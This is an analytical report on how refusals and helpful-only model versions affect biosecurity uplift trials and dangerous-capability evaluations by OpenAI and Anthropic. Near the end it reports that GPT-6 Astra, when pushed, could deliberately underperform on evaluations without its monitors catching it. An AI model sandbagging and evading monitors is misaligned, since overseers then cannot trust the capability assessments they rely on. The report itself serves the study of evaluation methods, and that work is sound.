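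The AI group used a tool that let them switch freely between models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through, but only 11% of participants used it. The control group could search the internet but had to avoid all AI, including the summaries that search engines show above results.

Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or about 3.5 times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but they label the interval as one for an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' ratios of correct to wrong answers.

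| Test | Internet only | With AI models | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| ABC-Bench, Fragment Design | 16.7% | 77.8% | no baseline |
| ABC-Bench, Screening Evasion | 0% | 0% | no baseline |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | no baseline |

Long-Form Virology is a design exercise that takes up to 13 hours. It was the only one of the eight benchmarks on which the AI group didn't score higher than the control group.

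The results on the static benchmarks come from only ten people, so they could depend a good deal on who they were. But the gaps are large, and the novices with AI also beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert baseline. The exception was the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT), where the novices with AI scored 25.3% and the experts 32.5%.

On most tests, the best model working alone scored higher than the novices who had access to it. On the MBCT, for example, models alone reached 49.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to novices using the models poorly. Refusals probably don't explain most of the gap, because a model that scores well on a test when asked directly can't be refusing many of its questions.

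### What the 89.6% figure measures

Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" in getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. Scale AI, which ran the study with SecureBio and two universities, uses stronger wording in its summary. It says that nearly 90% of participants indicated "no meaningful barriers" and concludes that refusals did not appear to "meaningfully limit access" to most of the relevant information.

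However, the published instructions for participants' notes included no question about refusals. Participants were asked when they had felt stuck, and when a model had been unhelpful, misleading or frustrating. A language model then labeled the notes, and it applied the label "jailbreak difficulty" to the 10.4% of the AI group who described struggling with safety filters or refusals. The other 89.6% includes people who never met a refusal and people who met one, switched models and didn't think it worth writing down.

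The percentages may be shares of cases rather than of people. They fit 8 cases out of 77, but the study had only 57 participants, so Zhang and colleagues probably counted some people more than once, perhaps once for each benchmark.

Another label, "LLM refusal", applied to 24.7% of the AI group and 22.1% of the control group. It can't be used to count refusals by AI models, because the control group had no AI models. The published codebook doesn't define the label, which may mean something else, such as a participant declining to use AI.

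Some participants also had experience evaluating language models, and Zhang and colleagues mention expert red-teamers, who test AI systems by trying to make them misbehave. Such people may regard a refusal as routine.

Many of the questions gave the models little reason to refuse. GPT-5.5 later refused none of the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test. Two other benchmarks in the study, LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, cover general research skills and academic knowledge. A safeguard can work properly and still allow ordinary laboratory questions, so a lack of complaints about such questions is poor evidence that refusals don't hinder people who ask for something dangerous.

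### Signs of refusals in the results

When Zhang and colleagues tested four models alone on Long-Form Virology, two refused most or all of the prompts, and each refusal counted as zero. The novices with AI outscored the average model, but that comparison means little because the refusals lowered the average. If two models scored zero, the other two averaged twice the published mean.

The same refusals might help explain why AI gave novices no advantage on Long-Form Virology, since the models that refused the prompts when tested alone may also have refused some participants, who would then have lost time. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that both groups had less need of AI because they received the key research paper. Their explanation is plausible, and one participant wrote that a model handled several parts of the exercise quickly.

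Both groups scored zero on Screening Evasion, yet one member of the AI group wrote of that task, "I didn't particularly feel stuck at any point." This person used a model to explain concepts and check ideas, and apparently found it useful. Participants can therefore report little difficulty even when they lack what they need to succeed.

Better evidence probably exists, because the tool logged every query except those to Google's Deep Research feature. Zhang and colleagues could use these logs to count the refusals and see whether each participant then switched models, searched the web or stopped. They could also compare accuracy on questions with and without a refusal. They haven't published any of these figures.

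The accuracy results support a narrower claim than the 89.6% figure. The novices got several times as many answers right as the control group, despite any refusals they met. Their lead would probably have been at least as large without refusals, but the study can't show how much larger.

### What switching does to the claim

Zhang and colleagues' novices could use several companies' models, which is realistic because real users can switch to another chatbot. The results therefore reflect the combined safeguards of all those models. With AI, the novices nearly quadrupled their score on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, but Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the same test when SecureBio ran it. A novice who had only Claude Opus 4 might have gained very little, unless it refused much less often in conversation than it did in SecureBio's tests.

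The study therefore doesn't measure how well any one company's refusals work. Participants could show high uplift even if that company's model refused every hazardous question, because they could get their answers elsewhere. To measure one company's safeguards, researchers would have to give a group of novices access to only that company's models.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that refusals are often less effective than plausible but wrong answers, because a user who is refused knows to try something else. The study didn't test this, since no group received deliberately wrong answers. Such answers would also make capability harder to measure. A grader can recognise a refusal and leave it out, but would record a deliberate error as ignorance, which would lower both the raw and the refusal-corrected scores.

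### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices with physical laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or only the internet (76 people). Both groups could attend 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Participants received safety training and a short course on using AI, but nobody taught them the laboratory methods or gave them protocols.

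The five tasks were accurate pipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA measurement. Cell culture, cloning and virus production were the core series, which models the main steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was harmless, and the tasks didn't fit together into a complete project.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The table gives the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, so a number above 1 means people succeeded more often with AI.

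| Outcome | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Pipetting | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Molecular cloning | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| RNA measurement | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

Every interval includes 1, so none of the differences is statistically significant. Cell culture came closest to significance, with success rates of 68.8% in the AI group and 55.3% in the internet group.

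Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimate that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. The AI group also got further through the procedures. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a higher share of the AI group completed the step.

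The null result for the core sequence is weak evidence that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. With the completion rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

### Which safeguards were on

Hong and colleagues state that the models "did not have safety classifiers enabled", which means the API filters were off. They don't say whether the models still had their refusal training. It was probably in place, because they describe ordinary model families such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4 and never mention helpful-only versions. They report no refusals and don't discuss them as a possible reason for the small effect.

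The models in the trial probably refused few requests. Participants asked about common techniques and harmless materials, and in SecureBio's BioTIER tests most models answered more than 98% of harmless biology prompts. Anyone who met a refusal could switch to another company's model. This is uncertain because Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of the equally routine MBCT in SecureBio's tests, and Claude models produced about a quarter of the AI text in the trial. Hong and colleagues analysed participants' transcripts for other purposes and could use them to check how often the models refused.

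The findings suggest other causes for the small benefit. In molecular cloning, the models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. People who used AI more did no better at cell culture than those who used it less.

Safeguards also can't easily explain why Zhang and colleagues found much more uplift than Hong and colleagues did, because the Hong trial was the one with its filters off. The difference in tasks is a more likely reason, since a novice can copy a correct answer from a chatbot into a test but still has to learn to keep cells alive.

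### What the trial says about a model without refusals

The formula for measured uplift gives a rough estimate of how much uplift refusals could have hidden. The combined estimate is 1.42, a gain of 42%. If refusals had denied participants help on 10% of the work, the ratio without refusals would be about 1.47. For the true ratio to be 2, refusals would have had to deny them help on 58% of the work, and it is hard to believe that Hong and colleagues would have overlooked that many refusals. A helpful-only version would therefore probably have raised success on these tasks only slightly more. The wide interval is a bigger source of doubt, because its upper end is 2.62 even before any correction for refusals.

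Using harmless materials in a trial can partly substitute for using a helpful-only version of the model. A released model may refuse to help grow a dangerous virus but explain the same technique for a safe one. If the laboratory work is similar enough, the trial shows roughly what a novice could do with a model that never refused. This only works for steps that the harmless and dangerous projects share. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the steps into one project. Models may be more likely to refuse help with overall planning, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on ABLE, so a helpful-only version could give planning help that the trial didn't measure.

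Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate "worst-case frontier risk", the phrase Wallace and colleagues used for their tests of gpt-oss. The trial used models from mid-2025, and many participants got less out of them than a skilled user would have. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the work includes judging whether cells look healthy.

Measuring directly how refusals affect uplift would require three groups of novices: one with only the internet, one with a released model and one with the helpful-only version of the same model. The difference between the last two groups would be the effect of the refusals. Such a trial would need many participants, and developers' own uplift trials have tended to be small. Hong and colleagues could not reliably detect a doubling even with 153 participants, and the difference between two versions of one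 model could be smaller than that.

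## How OpenAI and Anthropic use helpful-only versions in risk decisions

Before a release, developers have to decide whether the model is capable enough to need stronger safeguards, and they rely mainly on tests of the model itself. A helpful-only version matters most when a company wants to conclude that its model lacks a dangerous ability.

### Showing that an ability is present or absent

Suppose a company treats a score of *T* on some test as a warning sign. To conclude that a model reaches *T*, the company only needs a low estimate of the model's full score that is already at or above *T*. To conclude that the model falls short, it needs a high estimate that is still below *T*. With *r* and *a* as before, there are three possible results:

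- If (1 − *r*)*a* is at least *T*, the model passes, whatever it would have answered to the refused questions.
- If (1 − *r*)*a* + *r* is below *T*, the model falls short, again regardless of the refused questions.
- Otherwise, the refusals leave the result open.

A high refusal rate can make it impossible to show that a model falls below a threshold, or that it reaches one. The high estimate is never below the refusal rate *r*, so nobody can show that a model refusing 35% of a test falls below a 31% threshold, even if all its other answers are wrong. The low estimate is never above 1 − *r*, so nobody can show that a model refusing 29% of a test reaches 80%, even if all its other answers are right.

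A high score is ambiguous evidence of danger, as Ho and Berg argued, so it is much easier to show that a model passes a test than to show that it could help someone make a weapon.

Companies have strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer show that their models lacked the dangerous ability. In 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, as having High capability in biology, although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

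### OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's December 2024 system card for its reasoning model o1 showed scores from before and after safety training side by side, so readers could see how much the training had changed a result. In its 2026 documents, OpenAI instead counts refusals as correct answers on most biology tests.

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, Sol and the smaller Terra and Luna. OpenAI used four tests, each with its own threshold, to decide whether they reached High. Sol passed the threshold on virology troubleshooting (55.5%, threshold 31%) and TroubleshootingBench (48.0%, threshold 36.4%), but not on an open-ended version of ProtocolQA (43.5%, threshold 54%).

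OpenAI later compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-Rosalind-6 on the fourth test, which covers tacit knowledge. Terra scored highest of the three models, with 84.1% when refusals counted as correct, which is above the 80% threshold. The test has only 60 questions, so the standard error is almost 5 percentage points and Terra's true score could be below the threshold. Counting refusals as correct may also explain why a smaller model outscored Sol, since a model can gain points by refusing more.

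OpenAI's chart for this test leaves out the adjustment for refusals, so it shows a low score for GPT-5.4. The model had scored 65% when refusals counted as wrong, which is below the threshold, and 83.8% when they counted as right, which is above it.

OpenAI classified all three models as High. It concluded that none reached Critical because they fell short on all three biological design tests it used for that level. Its account of those tests doesn't mention a helpful-only version, although SecureBio had one of GPT-5.6 Sol for its own assessment. If Sol held back on any of the design tasks, its scores on them underestimate its ability and can't establish that the ability is absent.

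### GPT-6 Astra and the High threshold

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has both scores for all four High tests, so we can apply the three rules above:

| Test | Threshold | Refusals counted as wrong | Refusals counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
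| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |

Astra's refusals could change the result on only one of the four tests, tacit knowledge. It passes the first two thresholds even if every refusal is scored as wrong, and misses the third even if every refusal is scored as correct. On tacit knowledge, it refused more than a quarter of the questions, so its raw score could not have reached 80% even if it had answered all the others correctly. OpenAI counts this test as passed, for a total of three out of four, and classifies Astra as High as a precaution.

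The scores in the last column are less useful for comparing Astra with earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.0% on TroubleshootingBench, so Astra appears to have improved greatly if we use its 63.5% score, but not if we use its 48.4% score. Astra refused notably more than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the very large jumps in some scores mostly to safety training. A helpful-only score would show where in the range Astra's ability lies. OpenAI had a helpful-only version but published no scores from it on these four tests.

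SecureBio used yet another rule for Astra and left refusals out of its results. It scored Astra at 57.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, so the same document contains three scores for the model on that test. Part of the difference may come from the checkpoint and settings SecureBio used.

After correction for refusals, Astra scored 59.2% on World Class Bio (OpenAI's revised figure) and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.6%. These scores come from a pre-release checkpoint rather than the helpful-only version that SecureBio also had. Astra's lower score could therefore mean that it has less knowledge of specialist biology, or that the two models refused different questions.

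Helpful-only versions did allow a comparison of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the DNA-screening task. OpenAI reports 72.8% for Astra's version and 72.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol's, so there is no sign of a real improvement between the two models. SecureBio's own report gives a slightly lower score for Astra's version, 69.8%.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

To keep Astra out of the Critical category, OpenAI had to argue that the model lacked an ability. It says the Critical level involves especially dual-use subjects, many of which it has trained its models to refuse, so it reports helpful-only results for them. It used four prediction tasks. Three were new and based on unpublished laboratory data, so a model could not answer them by recalling the scientific literature.

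| Task | Threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Helpful-only version | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well altered gene-therapy viruses assemble (rank correlation) | 0.600 | 0.528 | not given separately | 0.529 |
| How single changes affect a human protein (R²) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| How well bat coronaviruses enter mammalian cells (composite score) | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| How viruses of bacteria evolve (error measure, lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 | not given |

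Of the three tasks with both scores, the helpful-only version did slightly better on two and slightly worse on one. All of these results are well short of the thresholds, so refusals can't be the main reason Astra missed them.

OpenAI also argues that the human protein task is easier than designing something new, because the model already has about half of the measurements and only has to predict the rest. If a model does poorly on this constrained task, it probably can't do the open-ended version either. This is the right kind of argument for showing that a model lacks a capability, but it would be weaker if designing a dangerous agent depended on a skill that none of the four tasks measures.

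OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and bases the three new ones partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It also describes all its evaluations as "a lower bound on potential capabilities", since better prompting, longer runs or further training might bring out more. Taken literally, a lower bound can't show that an ability is absent, so the conclusion that Astra isn't Critical depends on a judgement that better elicitation would not close the gaps between the scores and the thresholds. That seems plausible for the coronavirus task, where the score of 0.45 is far below the threshold of 0.75, and less certain for the gene-therapy task, where the score of 0.528 is much closer to the threshold of 0.600.

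A model can score low for reasons other than refusal, as one of the tests OpenAI is retiring shows. The model had to identify which of five similar designed proteins binds to a target. Astra and its helpful-only version both scored 0.0%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. Removing refusals made no difference, yet it seems unlikely that Astra understands proteins that much worse than its predecessor does. OpenAI also found a flaw in the test, which let some interim checkpoints work out from a label in the test software that exactly one of the five proteins was correct.

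### Claude Opus 4 and Anthropic's uplift trials

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Level 3, or ASL-3, is meant for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections with Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Opus 4 covers long-form virology tasks, questions about bioweapons, DNA-screening evasion, expert red-teaming and an uplift trial. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people in the trial had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. The institute compared seven companies and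 listed a trial of this kind only for Anthropic.

Because the safeguards had been removed, refusals probably hid almost none of the uplift. However, the groups were small, so the trial could detect a very large benefit but couldn't rule out a moderate one. If scores within each group had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points (an invented figure), the difference between two groups of nine would have a margin of error of about 20 points.

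The threshold was also hard to interpret. Ho and Berg point out that Anthropic defined significant additional risk as a fivefold improvement over the internet group, whose baseline was 25%. The AI group would therefore have had to score 125%, which was impossible if scores were capped at 100%. Anthropic didn't publish the range of possible scores, so readers couldn't tell whether any model could have reached the threshold.

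Anthropic called the protections for Opus 4 "precautionary and provisional" and explained that it could no longer clearly rule out the risk, though it had done so for every earlier model. It did not claim that Opus 4 had reached the ASL-3 level of ability. The trial participants had used a version without safeguards, so refusals could not have made the risk look lower than it was. The uncertainty came from the model's improved knowledge and the limits of the tests.

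For later models, Anthropic lists a virology uplift trial for Claude Opus 4.5, aimed at the next safety level, and a "creative biology" uplift trial for Claude Opus 4.6. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's risk evaluations, reports virology trial results for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. Average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 with Mythos Preview working as an agent. Participants helped by Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those helped by Opus 4.6. A plan with four critical errors would presumably still fail, so the trial shows progress between models but does not show that participants could have succeeded.

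### Mythos 5 and the limits of a clear judgement

Anthropic based its next risk assessment on Claude Mythos 5 rather than Fable 5, the configuration of the same model with filters that block most work in biology. Mythos 5 may still have refusal training, so it is not necessarily a helpful-only version. Evaluators would need to count any refusals before treating a low score as evidence that the model lacks the ability.

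By this time Anthropic was using two biological and chemical thresholds, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. It treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, though it acknowledged that the second judgement was much less clear than for previous models. Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. When a model is this close to a threshold, a modest error from refusals or weak elicitation could change its classification.

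In a simpler example from outside biology, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign by itself. The fully trained model refused, so the test did not measure its ability. The helpful-only version tried but remained well below the level needed, which is evidence that the model lacked the ability.

### Objections to helpful-only tests

A helpful-only version may come from an earlier checkpoint than the released model, so testing it could miss ability added by later training. A developer can avoid this by making the helpful-only version from the launch candidate, as with the two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol that SecureBio compared. Where that isn't possible, it can test several checkpoints and use the highest score. Anthropic appears to do something similar. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's description of a sample of dangerous-capability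 tests run on two partly trained snapshots, the final model, and a helpful-only version.

Removing refusals could damage the model's knowledge, even with a matching checkpoint. OpenAI found no such loss on general benchmarks when it made the helpful-only version of gpt-oss, but that result covers one model and one method. Astra's helpful-only version scored 0.35 on the human protein task, while the ordinary version scored 0.40. The difference could be due to chance or a small loss of ability.

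A loss of that size would not change the conclusion. If removing refusals had lowered the coronavirus score by the same proportion, the score without the loss would be 0.45 × 0.40 ÷ 0.35, or about 0.51, which is still below the threshold of 0.75. OpenAI also reports whichever version did better on the human protein task, which is sensible when the aim is a high estimate.

The helpful-only version may also still decline some requests. This is easy to account for if the evaluator publishes the remaining refusal rate, since a rate of 2% leaves only two percentage points of uncertainty in the score. Partial answers are harder to count. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI shifted from training models to either comply or refuse to training them to help as much as they safely can. In the paper's controlled experiments, this made answers more helpful without making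 them less safe. A model trained this way may give a correct but deliberately general answer to a biology question, which a grader could easily mistake for ignorance. OpenAI counts such answers together with refusals when it calculates its upper estimate on the tacit knowledge test.

A model could also underperform without giving any sign of it, and a count of refusals would miss this. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught, although this doesn't show that it did so in the biology tests. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade the 1,000 transcripts in its Opus 4.6 sample for deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness as well as refusals. This check is useful only if the model leaves some trace of underperformance in what it writes.

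Ordinary users never get a helpful-only version, which is a good reason to test the released product as well. But that test can't replace the helpful-only one when a company is deciding which safeguards the model needs. Some customers, including users of Mythos 5 and GPT-Rosalind-6, get versions with fewer restrictions, and a test with the safeguards on would underestimate the help available to them.

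### Epoch AI's critique and what has changed

In a June 2025 critique for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg examined eight companies and concluded that the existing tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. Their main complaints were that the public benchmarks were saturating quickly, companies disclosed too little about their other tests, and hardly any test covered physical skills or access to laboratories.

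Ho and Berg also raised the possibility that a company could have a motive to test too gently, since finding a dangerous ability means paying for safeguards and may mean delaying a product. Leaving refusals in a score would be an easy way to do this, because the score would still be accurate for the model as tested. They didn't accuse any company of doing so, and they thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3 for Opus 4, because the tests left the risk plausible even though they fell far short of proving it.

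Disclosure has improved in some respects. Ho and Berg found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave no clear risk thresholds for individual tests, but OpenAI now publishes one for each of its High and Critical tests. Researchers have also proposed a reporting standard, STREAM, which *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used to examine the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Outside testing has expanded too. SecureBio now gets helpful-only versions of OpenAI's models before release and runs the same tests on models from several companies, which Ho and Berg had found to be rare.

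The gap in physical testing is smaller but still open. Hong and colleagues tested novices in a real laboratory. OpenAI cites earlier laboratory uplift studies in its assessment of Astra and says that more of them might change its conclusion that the model is High. Saturation remains a problem. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four High tests, tacit knowledge and TroubleshootingBench, because newer models now seem to score similarly on them.

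Companies still define refusals differently. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on another developer's model, counts only an explicit statement of unwillingness as a refusal on most tests. For World Class Bio, it gives both the refusal rate and the accuracy with refusals excluded, so a reader can calculate the raw score and the full range of possible scores. But if Beam gives a deliberately vague answer, the developer's rule counts it as wrong, while OpenAI's counts it as one the model might have got right. The developer concluded that Beam has only a "Limited" effect on the risk of biological weapons. OpenAI's rule is more cautious for a conclusion like this, because the conclusion depends on showing that the model lacks an ability.
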